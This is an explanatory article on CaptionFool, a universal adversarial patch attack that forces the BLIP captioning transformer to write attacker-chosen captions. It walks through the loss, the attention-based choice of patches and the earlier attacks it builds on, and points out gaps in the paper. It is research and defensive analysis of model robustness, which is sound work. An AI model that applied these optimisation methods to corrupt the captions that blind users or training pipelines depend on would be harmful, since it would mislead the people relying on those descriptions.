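# Universal adversarial patches against transformer image-captioning models

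## How a captioning transformer reads an image, and what a universal patch attack is

An image-captioning model writes a sentence describing an image. Such models help blind people find out what a photograph shows, and AI developers use them to produce descriptions for training other systems. A universal adversarial patch is a pattern that an attacker computes once and can put over a small part of any image to push a model towards an output the attacker chose. Researchers first made such patches to attack image classifiers, which give an image one label from a fixed list. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) describes a related attack on BLIP, a captioning model that Salesforce Research released in 2022.

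A captioning model of this type has an image encoder, which turns pixels into vectors (lists of numbers), and a text decoder, which turns those vectors into words. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) traces how both parts changed. Early encoders were convolutional networks, which pass small filters over neighbouring pixels, and early decoders were recurrent networks, which carry a memory from word to word. Transformers, which are built around an operation called attention, later replaced both. BLIP uses a transformer for each part, and CaptionFool targets the attention inside them.

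### From pixels to token patches

BLIP's encoder is a vision transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design, which treats small squares of an image like words in a sentence. Cutting an image H pixels high and W pixels wide into squares P pixels on a side yields N = HW/P² squares. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *BLIP*, pre-trained their model on crops of 224 by 224 pixels and used 384 by 384 for captioning. With squares of 16 by 16 pixels, the captioning model therefore works on 384 × 384 / 256 = 576 squares, called token patches, in 24 rows of 24.

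Each token patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colours. The encoder multiplies them by a learned matrix to get a single vector, then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the square's place in the grid. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the network starts training with no information about which squares are adjacent and must learn all such relations from data. The same pattern in two different squares therefore enters the encoder as two different vectors, and the design does not guarantee that it will have the same effect in both.

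The encoder then adds one more vector, the class token, to the front of the list, which now has 576 + 1 = 577 entries. The class token doesn't correspond to any pixels. It starts as the same learned vector for every image, and its state after the last layer serves as a summary of the whole image.

This extra entry explains a miscount in CaptionFool. Parekh writes that the encoder divides the image into 577 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and gives the size of the attacks that change whole token patches as 3, 5 or 7 out of 577. But 577 patches would cover 147,712 pixels, and the image has 147,456, which is 576 patches. The remaining token is the class token. The error barely affects the reported attack size, since seven patches are about 1.2% of either total. It could matter when an attack ranks all 577 tokens by importance, because the class token may rank near the top and has no pixels to change.

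Li and colleagues trained BLIP with two sizes of encoder, base and large. Parekh does not say which size was attacked, but both divide the image into squares 16 pixels wide, so they have the same number of tokens.

### Self-attention and cross-attention

When the vectors enter the first layer, each one holds information about its own square only, and self-attention mixes them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) defined the version that transformers use. The layer computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it scores every token by taking the dot product of the first token's query with the other's key, including its own, and dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the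 total. The result for the token is the weighted sum of all the values. In matrix form, this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

Suppose an image has only three tokens, whose values are the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, and the model is updating the first token. That token's query gives scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the three tokens. An attacker then alters the pixels under the third token so that its score rises from 0 to 4, and nothing else changes.

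| Token | Value | Score before | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 0.09 | 4 | 0.84 |
| Weighted sum | | | 14.2 | | 27.3 |

The attacker has not touched the pixels under the first token, yet its updated value now comes mostly from the third. (In a real model the altered pixels would change the third token's value as well, which gives the attacker a further means of control.)

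Because softmax is exponential, a moderate lead in score becomes a very large lead in weight, so a tiny area can gain a large influence among 577 tokens. If all scores are equal, seven tokens together receive 7/577 of the weight, about 1.2%, in line with their share of the image. For the seven to receive half the weight, their scores must exceed the others' by ln(570/7), which is about 4.4.

Real encoders are harder to capture than this suggests, because an attack has to shift many sets of attention weights at once. The base vision transformer has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads that run in parallel and have their own queries and keys. Every layer also adds a token's old vector to its new one, so some of the original content survives. But an attack spreads more easily than it would in a convolutional network, where each filter covers only a small neighbourhood and a local disturbance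 needs several layers to spread. Self-attention in a vision transformer is global, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues note, so a changed square can affect every other token from the first layer on.

Cross-attention uses the same formula, but the queries come from the partly written caption, while the keys and values come from the encoder's output. If the scores in the table were for the next word of a caption, the visual information available for choosing that word would be 14.2 with the clean image and 27.3 with the attacked one.

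### How BLIP writes a caption

Li and colleagues designed BLIP's text half to run in three modes. The first encodes a sentence by itself, for comparison with an image. The second takes a sentence and an image together and classifies whether they match. The third, the image-grounded decoder, generates captions and is the mode CaptionFool attacks. The matching and captioning modes share all their weights except those in self-attention, which covers the whole sentence in the matching mode but only the words already written in the captioning mode.

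The decoder receives a start-of-sentence marker and the fixed prompt "a picture of", which Li and colleagues added because it gave slightly better captions. In each decoder block, self-attention combines the words so far, then cross-attention brings in the 577 image vectors, and a small feed-forward network processes the result. The decoder then assigns every entry in its vocabulary a probability of being the next piece of text. The probability of a whole caption is the product of the probabilities at each step, p(w₁ | image) × p(w₂ | w₁, image) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂, image), and so on to the last word.

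BLIP writes captions using beam search, which keeps several partial sentences and extends those with the highest total probability, rather than just taking the most likely word each time. Li and colleagues kept three partial sentences and limited captions to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). The resulting captions are short and plain, such as "a flock of birds flying over a lake at sunset".

An attacker can exploit two features of this process. First, the decoder gets information about the picture only through cross-attention to the encoder's output, so an attacker who controls that output controls all the visual information the decoder receives. Second, each word the decoder generates becomes input for the words after it. If altered pixels make "balloon" the most likely word after "a picture of a", the decoder will generate the rest of the sentence to fit a balloon. The attacker still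 has to overcome the decoder's bias toward ordinary captions, which it learned from people's descriptions of everyday scenes and which does not depend on the pixels.

### Captioning since BLIP

BLIP had the best results on several captioning and retrieval benchmarks when it appeared. Parekh still describes the target as state of the art, which was fair in 2022 but no longer is in 2026. People now mostly caption images by prompting a general-purpose vision-language model. *CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 such models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, with the single prompt "Please describe this image in detail." Average caption length ranged from 173 tokens for GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, to 561 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even the shortest average is more than eight times BLIP's maximum.

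Caption quality has also improved. *CapArena* (2025), in which human judges compared detailed captions, found that the leading models of that time, including GPT-4o, had for the first time matched or surpassed people at detailed captioning. Developers of other systems now treat captioning as a routine service. For example, *Pristine Models* (2026) captioned the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, by prompting Gemini 3.1 Pro for about forty words on each.

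Researchers still build dedicated captioners, but they tend to start from a general model. In *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning*, Ji, Jin and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, with rewards for accurate and complete descriptions. Qwen3-VL-8B has 8 billion parameters, compared with about 250 million for BLIP with its base encoder.

Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides modern vision-language models into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's vectors. BLIP has smaller versions of all three, and many current encoders still cut the image into squares. An attack on BLIP is therefore relevant to newer systems, but these similarities are not evidence that it works on them.

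### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that an attacker computes to make a model produce a wrong output. In early attacks on image classifiers, the attacker ran a separate optimisation for each photograph to find pixel changes that were too small for a person to notice but made the classifier mislabel the photograph.

Attacks since then differ in three main ways. A perturbation may work on one image or on nearly all images. It may be faint noise spread over the whole image or a change of any strength confined to a small area. The attacker may want any wrong output or a particular one.

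The first universal perturbation was faint and was not designed to produce a particular label. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single vector v, under a fixed size limit, that would change a classifier's label on most natural images when added to them. Their algorithm starts with v at zero and goes through a set of images one at a time, skipping any whose label the current v already changes. For each remaining image, it finds the smallest extra change that would alter the label, adds this to v, and scales v back if it exceeds the limit. It repeats the pass until v changes the label on a large enough share of the images.

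The method used 10,000 images to compute a perturbation that altered no pixel value by more than 10, on a scale that runs to about 250. This perturbation changed the label on between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 other images, depending on which of six convolutional networks was the target. Even a perturbation computed from 500 images fooled one of the networks, GoogLeNet, on more than 30% of unseen images. Since 500 is fewer than one image for each of the 1,000 classes, the perturbation cannot have been a collection of patterns that each worked on a particular kind of object. The attackers did not choose the new labels, but the perturbed images tended to fall into a few dominant classes.

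In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made the opposite choice on the other two points. They replaced one region of the image without trying to hide the change, allowed the pixels there to take any value, and optimised them to raise the probability of one chosen label. To make the patch universal, they averaged this objective over many photographs, and over random positions, sizes and rotations. In their best-known demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. After they placed a printed sticker beside the banana, the classifier labelled the scene a toaster with 99% confidence.

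Brown and colleagues attribute this to how classification works. A photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so a classifier learns to pick the most salient item, and an optimised patch can be far more salient than any real object. A photograph of an actual toaster, pasted in as a control, worked much less well. They expected a model that locates every object in a scene to detect a toaster where the patch lies and still label everything else correctly.

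Captioning falls somewhere between these two tasks. A caption can mention several objects, so a patch might add a toaster to the description and leave the banana in it. But BLIP's captions are short, so a salient enough patch might keep the other objects out of the caption. Either outcome is consistent with Brown and colleagues' reasoning.

### CaptionFool's threat model

CaptionFool is a universal, targeted attack that changes only a small part of the image. Unlike the toaster sticker, it makes the model output a sentence, and it alters the same squares of the encoder's grid in every image, whereas the sticker can be placed anywhere in the scene.

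Parekh assumes a white-box attacker with full access to BLIP's architecture, weights and gradients but not to its training data. Parekh reports that this attacker can make BLIP generate arbitrary target captions by changing seven token patches, with a success rate of 94 to 96%.

The attack relies mainly on gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel value would raise or lower the probability of the target caption. Training a captioning model adjusts its weights to make human-written captions likely for the pictures they describe. The attacker keeps those weights fixed and instead changes pixels until the target caption becomes likely for pictures it does not describe. With seven token patches, the attacker can adjust 1,792 pixels, or 5,376 colour values.

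Lacking the training data does not hinder the attacker much, because any ordinary photographs will do for the optimisation. Parekh used 20 from Flickr30k, a public collection. Parekh also presents the small number of squares as a way of keeping the change imperceptible. The altered area is small, but a strongly altered square looks like a block of noise to anyone who examines the picture. The attack is therefore better suited to settings where software captions images and nobody checks them.

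White-box access is a realistic assumption for BLIP, because Salesforce published the model. It is much less realistic for captioning in 2026. Six of the 13 models that Huang and colleagues tested are closed, meaning only their developers have the weights. An attacker could not compute these gradients for a closed model, and would have to build the pattern on another model and test whether it also worked on the closed one.

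## Optimising one perturbation for one target caption over many images

CaptionFool treats the search for a universal perturbation as a minimisation problem. The attacker picks a target caption c, such as "a picture of a balloon", and a small set X of ordinary photographs. Parekh then looks for the perturbation δ and the mask M that give the lowest value of

Σ L(f(x + δ ⊙ M), c), summed over every photograph x in X.

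Here f is the captioning model and L is the language-modelling loss, which is low when the model gives the target caption a high probability. The perturbation δ has one entry for every colour value in the image. The mask M is 1 for entries inside the chosen token patches and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so δ has no effect outside those patches. The photograph x changes between terms of the sum, while δ, M and c stay the same.

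The formula calls for optimising δ and the mask M together, but the published algorithm first chooses M by finding which squares receive the most attention across the photographs, and then optimises only δ. The result may therefore be weaker than the best perturbation possible with the same number of squares.

The formula also adds δ to the photograph instead of replacing the squares, so some of the original content may remain. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, adding 0.3 turns pixels of 0.2 and 0.6 into 0.5 and 0.9, which still differ. If no pixel can exceed 1, adding 1 turns both into 1 and removes the difference. Parekh writes that the algorithm keeps δ within limits but does not say what they are, so it is unclear how much of the photograph remains inside the altered squares.

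### Scoring the target caption word by word

Since a caption's probability is a product over its words, its logarithm is a sum. For a caption of T words, the loss is

L = −[ln p(w₁ | image) + ln p(w₂ | image, w₁) + … + ln p(w_T | image, w₁, …, w_{T−1})].

A word with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. A word with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.001 adds 6.91.

The attacker computes each of these probabilities by giving the decoder the earlier words of the target caption instead of the decoder's own output. This is teacher forcing, which developers also use to train captioning models. Parekh describes the loss as a comparison between the generated caption and the target, but the algorithm runs BLIP on the images together with the target caption, which amounts to teacher forcing.

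Teacher forcing gives the attacker usable gradients because it works with the probabilities the model assigns to the target caption's words, which shift slightly when any pixel changes. If the model instead generated its own caption, a tiny change to a pixel would usually leave its choice of words the same, so the attacker would have no useful gradient to follow.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a lawn. The table gives invented probabilities for the target caption before and after the attack. The last row is the end marker, which the decoder has to predict to stop.

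| Words supplied so far | Next word scored | Probability, clean | Loss, clean | Probability, attacked | Loss, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | a | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| a | picture | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| a picture | of | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| a picture of | a | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| a picture of a | balloon | 0.0005 | 7.60 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| a picture of a balloon | (end marker) | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
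| Total | | | 14.28 | | 1.94 |

The probability of the whole caption rises from about 6 in 10 million to about 14%. Most of the improvement comes from "balloon". The decoder gives each vocabulary entry a raw score, called a logit, before applying softmax. Raising the target word's logit lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the word's current probability. On the clean photograph that rate is 0.9995 for "balloon" and 0.1 for "of", so the least likely target words have the most influence on the gradient descent updates.

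Li and colleagues trained BLIP with label smoothing, a slight variation on this loss that spreads a tenth of the target probability across the whole vocabulary. If an attacker reused BLIP's own loss function, the loss would be lowest when each target word had a probability of about 0.9 instead of 1, which still makes it the most likely word by a wide margin.

A low loss does not guarantee that the decoder will write the target caption, because during generation the decoder predicts each word from its own previous words. If it always took the most likely word, the attacker would only need each target word to be the most likely one after the target words before it, since each correct word would lead to the next. Beam search can still choose a different caption. Suppose "a" has probability 0.5 and "balloon" then has 0.4, while "two" has probability 0.4 and "dogs" then has 0.9. Even if each target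 word in "a balloon" is the most likely at its own step, beam search ranks "two dogs" higher, by 0.36 to 0.20. The attacker is safe from this only when the target caption has a large share of the total probability. Above 0.5, no other caption can be more likely.

### The words that the prompt already supplies

Parekh builds every target caption from the template "a picture of a [target term]". The first three words match the fixed prompt that BLIP uses to start its captions.

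Li's (2022) source code for the captioner leaves the prompt words out of the training loss, starts each new caption with them and removes them before returning the result. A configuration file for the captioner on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, sets the same prompt. Parekh took BLIP from LAVIS, a Salesforce software library, where *Example on Finetuning BLIP on COCO-Captioning* also sets the prompt to "a picture of" for training on COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes.

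If Parekh kept this default, the attack has to force only "a", "balloon" and the end marker. This lowers the clean photograph's loss in the table from 14.28 to 9.57, of which "balloon" accounts for 7.60. Since "a" is already likely after "a picture of", the attack mainly has to change the noun. A rare target word may be harder to force, because the decoder's vocabulary may contain it only as several tokens, each of which adds a term to the loss.

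Parekh does not say whether the default prompt was in place, but the example outputs suggest that it was. They include "a balloon with a heart on it" and "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle", neither of which begins with "a picture of". A decoder following the target caption without a prompt would have included those words in its output.

The same examples depart from the target caption in other ways. In the balloon caption, the decoder put the target word where the template does but then kept generating text, although the loss rewards stopping there. BLIP's minimum caption length may have forced it to continue. By default, Li's code forbids captions shorter than 10 tokens, including the prompt. Under that setting, no perturbation could have produced exactly "a picture of a balloon", because it is too short. The configuration file lowers the minimum to 5, which the target caption meets.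 Parekh does not report which minimum applied.

The motorcycle caption departs from the template at the first noun and mentions the bottle only at the end, after what appears to be a description of the real photograph. Teacher forcing never scores "bottle" in that position. The altered squares probably put something bottle-like into the encoder's output, which then influenced every later word.

An attacker who switched to another captioner would need to adapt the template. *BLIP-2* (2023), the paper on BLIP's successor, gives that model's starting prompt as "a photo of".

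### Earlier attacks on one photograph at a time

The objective goes back to attacks on older captioning models with a convolutional encoder and a recurrent decoder. In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) presented the Show-and-Fool method and tested it on the Show-and-Tell captioner. They computed a separate perturbation for each photograph, spread it over the whole image and kept it faint. They minimised k × loss + ‖δ‖², where ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared pixel changes and k sets the balance between success and faintness. They started with k = 1, kept multiplying it by ten until the attack worked, and then looked for a smaller value that still worked. Each run took 1,000 gradient steps, or about 38 seconds.

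They used two versions of the loss for a full target caption. One was the negative log-probability, the same kind of loss that CaptionFool uses. The other took the highest logit of any other word at each position and subtracted the target word's logit. Once the target word led by a set margin, increasing its lead no longer reduced the loss, so the optimisation could move on to words that were not yet in the lead.

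Chen and colleagues also devised a targeted-keyword method, in which the chosen words could appear anywhere in the caption. For each keyword, the loss counted only the position where that keyword was closest to being the model's top choice. They couldn't use ordinary teacher forcing without a complete target sentence, so they supplied the model's caption for the unaltered photograph and replaced it every five steps with the model's current caption. Two keywords could also compete for the same position, as "dog" and "cat" might after "a", so the loss ignored a keyword at any position where another keyword was already the top choice.

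The tests used 1,000 COCO photographs. The caption attack succeeded if the generated caption matched the target sentence exactly, and the keyword attack succeeded if the caption contained every keyword.

| Target | Success with logit loss | Success with log-probability loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact caption | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| One keyword | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 96.9% |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 95.7% |

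In one case, a photograph of a cake received the caption "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee." The two losses did about equally well, but Chen and colleagues recommend the logit loss for testing models in general, because some defences make the gradients of probabilities vanish.

These rates were achieved with favourable targets. Chen and colleagues used captions, or words from captions, that Show-and-Tell had generated for other photographs, because a captioner cannot be expected to produce a kind of sentence absent from its training data. The phrase "a picture of a" preceded nouns throughout BLIP's captioning training, so only the target word in CaptionFool's template may be unusual.

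Chen and colleagues also tested whether attacking the encoder alone would be enough. They applied two standard attacks on image classifiers to the network that Show-and-Tell used as its encoder. Both attacks made that network output the chosen label every time. But Show-and-Tell's captions for the same images mentioned the label, or a broader category containing it, in only 34.5% of cases for one attack and 22.4% for the other. An attack on a caption therefore has to include the decoder in the optimisation, as CaptionFool does.

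Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, generalised the problem to partial captions, in which the attacker fixes the words at some positions, such as "a man … a horse in a field", and the model fills in the rest. The probability of a partial caption is the sum over every possible way of filling the gaps, which are far too many to compute. Their better-performing method, generalised expectation maximisation, alternates between estimating the three most likely words for each gap and adjusting the pixels to make the fixed words more probable given those estimates.

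Xu and colleagues' other method pushes the target caption's score above that of its strongest rival by a margin. Show-and-Fool's logit loss also used a margin, but they objected that it scored every rival word as if the target words came before it. In a real rival caption, each word depends on the earlier words of that caption, as "dogs" follows "two" in the example above. Their method therefore finds the rival by having the model predict each word from the words it has already generated.

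On 5,000 pairs of photograph and target caption, generalised expectation maximisation produced the exact caption 99.3% of the time on the captioner Show-Attend-and-Tell, 99.2% on SCST, and only 44.0% on Show-and-Tell. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the decoder receives the image. The first two decoders receive visual information at every word, but Show-and-Tell's receives the image once, at the start, so the attacker's influence fades as the sentence goes on, and success fell at later word positions.

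BLIP's decoder also does this, through cross-attention, so it should be among the easier designs to force into a target caption. CaptionFool's template also places the target word almost at the start. This is an extrapolation, since Xu and colleagues did not test transformers.

When Xu and colleagues ran Show-and-Fool on the same copy of Show-and-Tell as their own method, its best version produced the exact caption 65.9% of the time, against 71.3% for theirs. Chen and colleagues had reported 95.8% for Show-and-Fool. Much of the gap between the two Show-and-Fool results probably arose because Xu and colleagues fixed the weight given to attack success over faintness, while Chen and colleagues raised it until the attack worked. Xu and colleagues caution that their comparison does not settle which method is better.

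Leaving words free made the attack on Show-Attend-and-Tell less successful, with the success rate falling from 99.3% when every word was fixed to 56.0% with three gaps. In *Supplementary Material for Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning*, Xu, Wu and colleagues attribute some failures to words that often occur together. For the target "a … of people playing … game of soccer", the model filled the second gap with "soccer" because "playing soccer" is a common phrase, and the fixed words after it no longer fitted. CaptionFool's template leaves no gaps of this kind before the target word.

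### CaptionFool's loop

CaptionFool keeps the log-probability loss for a full target caption but replaces the faint perturbation for one photograph with a strong one that all photographs share. It starts from random values for δ and an empty mask. One pass of the photographs through BLIP yields the attention weights that determine the mask. The algorithm then repeats the following steps, up to 150 times:

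1. Add the masked perturbation to every photograph in the batch.
2. Run BLIP on the altered photographs with the target caption and compute the language-modelling loss.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to δ, and combine it with the gradient of the attention loss, which has a weight of 0.005.
4. Update δ with Adam, a standard gradient method, and bring any value that exceeds the limits back inside them.

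All the photographs share δ, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients from each photograph. Suppose raising one colour value slightly would change the loss by −4 on one photograph, +3 on another and −2 on a third. The sum is −3, so the update raises the value, even though this slightly weakens the attack on the second photograph. Changes that help on most photographs accumulate, while those that help on some and hurt equally on others cancel out.

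Parekh used large steps, setting Adam's learning rate, which roughly determines how far each value moves in one step, to 0.8 and reducing it by 5% every 30 steps. A few such steps can move a pixel across its whole range. Chen and colleagues used 0.005 and Xu and colleagues used 0.001, which fits their different aim of keeping the noise invisible, although the scales are not strictly comparable.

Running 150 steps over 15 photographs takes 2,250 passes through the model. Show-and-Fool needs several thousand passes for each new photograph, whereas CaptionFool needs a new optimisation only for each new target word. Parekh's main experiments cover 28 target words at three patch budgets, for a total of 84 perturbations.

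Parekh used another 50 Flickr photographs for validation (tuning the settings and deciding when to stop) and 50 COCO photographs for the final test. Testing on a different collection is sound, because a perturbation that depended on peculiarities of the Flickr photographs would probably fail on it. The COCO photographs were not used in the optimisation, but they may have been in BLIP's training data, since Li and colleagues trained it on COCO. Parekh does not say whether the test photographs came from the part of COCO that Li and colleagues held back from training.

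Parekh gives conflicting details about the Flickr photographs. When describing the datasets, Parekh reports computing each perturbation from 20 Flickr30k images, but when describing the experiments, Parekh gives the source as Flickr8k, a different collection. The listed batch size is 15, and since the algorithm uses a single batch throughout, five of the 20 images would go unused. For a second version of the attack, which scatters its changes over individual pixels, the batch size is 40, twice the number of images Parekh reports using. Parekh withheld the code and the perturbations to limit misuse, so readers cannot check which figures are right.

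### Why a shared perturbation has to overpower the image

An attack on one photograph can exploit what the photograph already shows. If the photograph contains a round red lampshade, a few well-placed changes may be enough to make the encoder's output resemble its output for a balloon. A shared perturbation cannot rely on such a feature, because it has to produce "balloon" whatever the photograph shows.

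The perturbation also has to be strong enough for the most difficult photographs. Suppose that after "a picture of a", the logit for "dog" exceeds the logit for "balloon" by 8 in one photograph, and the logit for "train" exceeds the logit for "balloon" by 11 in another. An attack on the dog photograph alone has to change the difference by a little over 8. A perturbation for both has to change it by more than 11, and by more again if it is to work on unseen photographs with even clearer subjects. The cross-entropy loss automatically gives difficult photographs more weight, because the size of its gradient with respect to the "balloon" logit is one minus the probability of "balloon". The gradient is 0.05 in size where that probability is 0.95 and 0.90 where it is 0.10, so the difficult photographs dominate the summed gradient.

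The position of the changes adds a further constraint. On Show-Attend-and-Tell and SCST, Xu and colleagues noticed that the noise gathered in particular areas of each photograph. In the two cases they examined closely, the decoder attended to these areas as it generated the caption. An attack on one photograph can thus place its changes where the model already attends. CaptionFool's squares stay in the same place while the subject's position varies from picture to picture, so the perturbation must itself draw the model's attention to them. This account of why a shared perturbation must dominate is an interpretation that fits the objective, as Parekh did not measure how much of the original content remains in the encoder's output.

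### Why so few photographs might be enough

The optimisation adjusts 5,376 colour values in seven token patches but has only 45 predictions to fit, assuming the prompt is in place and "balloon" is a single token, so that each of the 15 photographs has three scored tokens. A perturbation could fit all 45 by exploiting chance features of those photographs and then fail on any others. The high success rates on COCO show that the perturbations did not overfit in this way.

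A few varied photographs may work almost as well as thousands for optimising the perturbation. One likely reason is that the target caption is the same for every photograph. A classifier needs many examples because it has to respond differently to different images, but the perturbation only has to produce one caption. The photographs mainly serve to keep it from depending on any one of them.

BLIP's weights already link certain visual patterns to the word "balloon", which may also help the attacker, who then only has to find an exaggerated version of one. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Parekh also forced "eschew", a verb with no visual appearance, on 94% of the test photographs. For a word like that, the optimisation must find a pattern that leads the decoder to the word without depicting anything.

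How much the attack can change each pixel probably matters as well. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used hundreds or thousands of photographs, but they could change each pixel only slightly, so they had to find directions in which many images were already close to changing label. CaptionFool can change its few squares much more, and may need fewer examples for that reason, although the models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Parekh did not vary the number of photographs. Repeating the attack with 1, 5, 20 and 100 photographs, and testing each perturbation on the same COCO images, would show how much the number matters.

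## Choosing the patches and drawing attention to them

Parekh chooses which square patches to alter by adapting a method from *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an attack on image classifiers. *Patch-Fool* altered between one and four token patches of a photograph to make a vision transformer mislabel it. The pixels in those patches could take any value, and the attack computed a new perturbation for every photograph.

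Earlier attacks spread faint noise over a whole photograph, which hardly changed where a vision transformer's tokens attended, even in the deeper layers. Vision transformers also withstood such noise better than convolutional networks. Under one standard attack, the transformer DeiT-S still labelled 53.7% of images correctly, compared with 35.0% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar size. Fu and colleagues therefore suspected that an attack would work better if it concentrated on whole token patches, the units that attention compares.

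### Ranking squares by the attention they receive

Patch-Fool first runs the model on the clean photograph and records the attention weights in one layer. The importance of token j in that layer is

s_j = Σ a_j(h, i), summed over every head h and every token i,

where a_j(h, i) is the weight that token i gives to token j in head h. The attack alters the square with the highest score, or the top few squares if the patch budget allows more.

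In each head, the attention weights from each token sum to 1, so the average score is 1 per head. If a layer has 12 heads, a token with a score of 36 receives three times the average attention.

Fu and colleagues take the scores from the fifth layer by default, because by the later layers each token contains so much information from the others that it no longer represents its own square. In their tests on DeiT-B, a larger transformer with 12 layers, the early layers generally gave better results.

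### The attention loss and conflicting gradients

Choosing a square that already receives attention gives the attacker a head start. Patch-Fool then tries to increase that attention while it optimises the pixels. Its attention loss for a layer has the same form as the importance score, but is computed for the altered square p on the altered photograph. The attacker maximises

J = J_CE + α Σ J_ATTN, with the attention loss J_ATTN summed over the layers.

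J_CE is the classifier's cross-entropy loss, which rises as the correct label becomes less likely. The weight α is 0.002.

These two aims can conflict, because a pixel change that draws more attention may also make the correct label more likely. Patch-Fool handles this with a projection step. It takes the dot product of the two gradients, and if the result is negative, it removes the part of the attention gradient that opposes the classification gradient:

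g_ATTN − (g_ATTN · g_CE / ‖g_CE‖²) g_CE.

Suppose the attacker can adjust only two pixel values, the classification gradient is (3, 0) and the weighted attention gradient is (−2, 4). Adding them gives (1, 4), which cancels two thirds of the progress on classification. Their dot product is −6, so the projection subtracts (−6/9) × (3, 0) = (−2, 0) from the attention gradient and leaves (0, 4). The combined update is (3, 4), which keeps all the progress on classification and still draws attention.

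Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) introduced the projection in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* to train one network on several tasks. They argue that conflicting gradients do the most harm when one is much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply. Their method projects each task's gradient to remove the part that conflicts with another's. Patch-Fool projects only the attention gradient, so misclassification takes priority.

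Fu and colleagues tested each part on 2,500 ImageNet photographs. The table gives DeiT-B's robust accuracy, which is 81.9% without an attack. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| How the attack chose squares | Attention loss | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | None | 24.76% | 2.22% | 0.20% | 0.04% |
| By size of pixel gradients | None | 24.67% | 1.56% | 0.20% | 0.04% |
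| By attention | None | 22.12% | 1.32% | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| By attention | With projection | 18.95% | 1.00% | 0.08% | 0.04% |
| By attention | Simply added | 63.46% | 16.11% | 1.96% | 0.10% |

With one patch, choosing it by attention lowered robust accuracy by 2.6 points, and the attention loss with projection lowered it by a further 3.2. These gains are modest because an attack on a random square with the ordinary loss already fooled the model on most images. Some of the difference may be noise, because the comparison of layers gives 21.03% for the default fifth layer, about a point below the 22.12% in this table. With four patches, every selection rule left only one photograph in 2,500 correctly labelled.

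Adding the attention loss without the projection weakened the attack far more than either refinement strengthened it. The relative sizes of the two loss terms may explain this. DeiT-B has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and every head computes a set of attention weights for each of 197 tokens, including the class token. That makes 28,368 sets. If the altered square captured all the attention, the attention term would reach 28,368 × 0.002, or about 57. The cross-entropy loss is only 6.9 when a classifier spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 labels. An optimiser could therefore gain more by attracting attention than by changing the label. Fu and colleagues report only that direct addition converged poorly.

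### Why dense, strong changes work

Two variants of Patch-Fool show when vision transformers are the kind of network more vulnerable to attack. One learns which pixels to change and limits how many it changes. The other changes whole squares but limits how far each colour value may move.

| Change to the photograph | DeiT-S robust accuracy | ResNet-50 robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| About 25 pixels in one square | 68.99% | 57.01% |
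| About 250 pixels in one square | 7.89% | 24.00% |
| About 250 pixels anywhere | 3.57% | 0.16% |
| One whole square, each value moved by at most 8/255 | 66.83% | 51.16% |
| One whole square, each value moved by at most 128/255 | 14.50% | 24.64% |
| One whole square, no limit | 6.25% | 24.00% |

The transformer was more robust than the convolutional network to faint or scattered changes, but less robust to strong changes that filled a square. Scattering 250 pixels still lowered the transformer's accuracy more than packing them into one square, because the attack could choose from many more positions. The advantage of scattering was far larger against the convolutional network. CaptionFool makes strong, dense changes, and its scattered-pixel variant must alter at least a fifth of the image to work reliably.

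Strongly changing all 256 pixels of a square can move its token's vector much further than a faint change would, which gives the token a chance to stand out from all the others in the attention calculation.

### How one key can capture the other tokens

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) explain in *Give Me Your Attention* how a single token can draw attention from nearly all the others. In trained vision transformers, the tokens' queries often form one cluster and their keys another, so moving one key towards the query cluster raises its score with nearly all the queries at once. If the queries pointed in many different directions, moving a key towards some of them would move it away from others.

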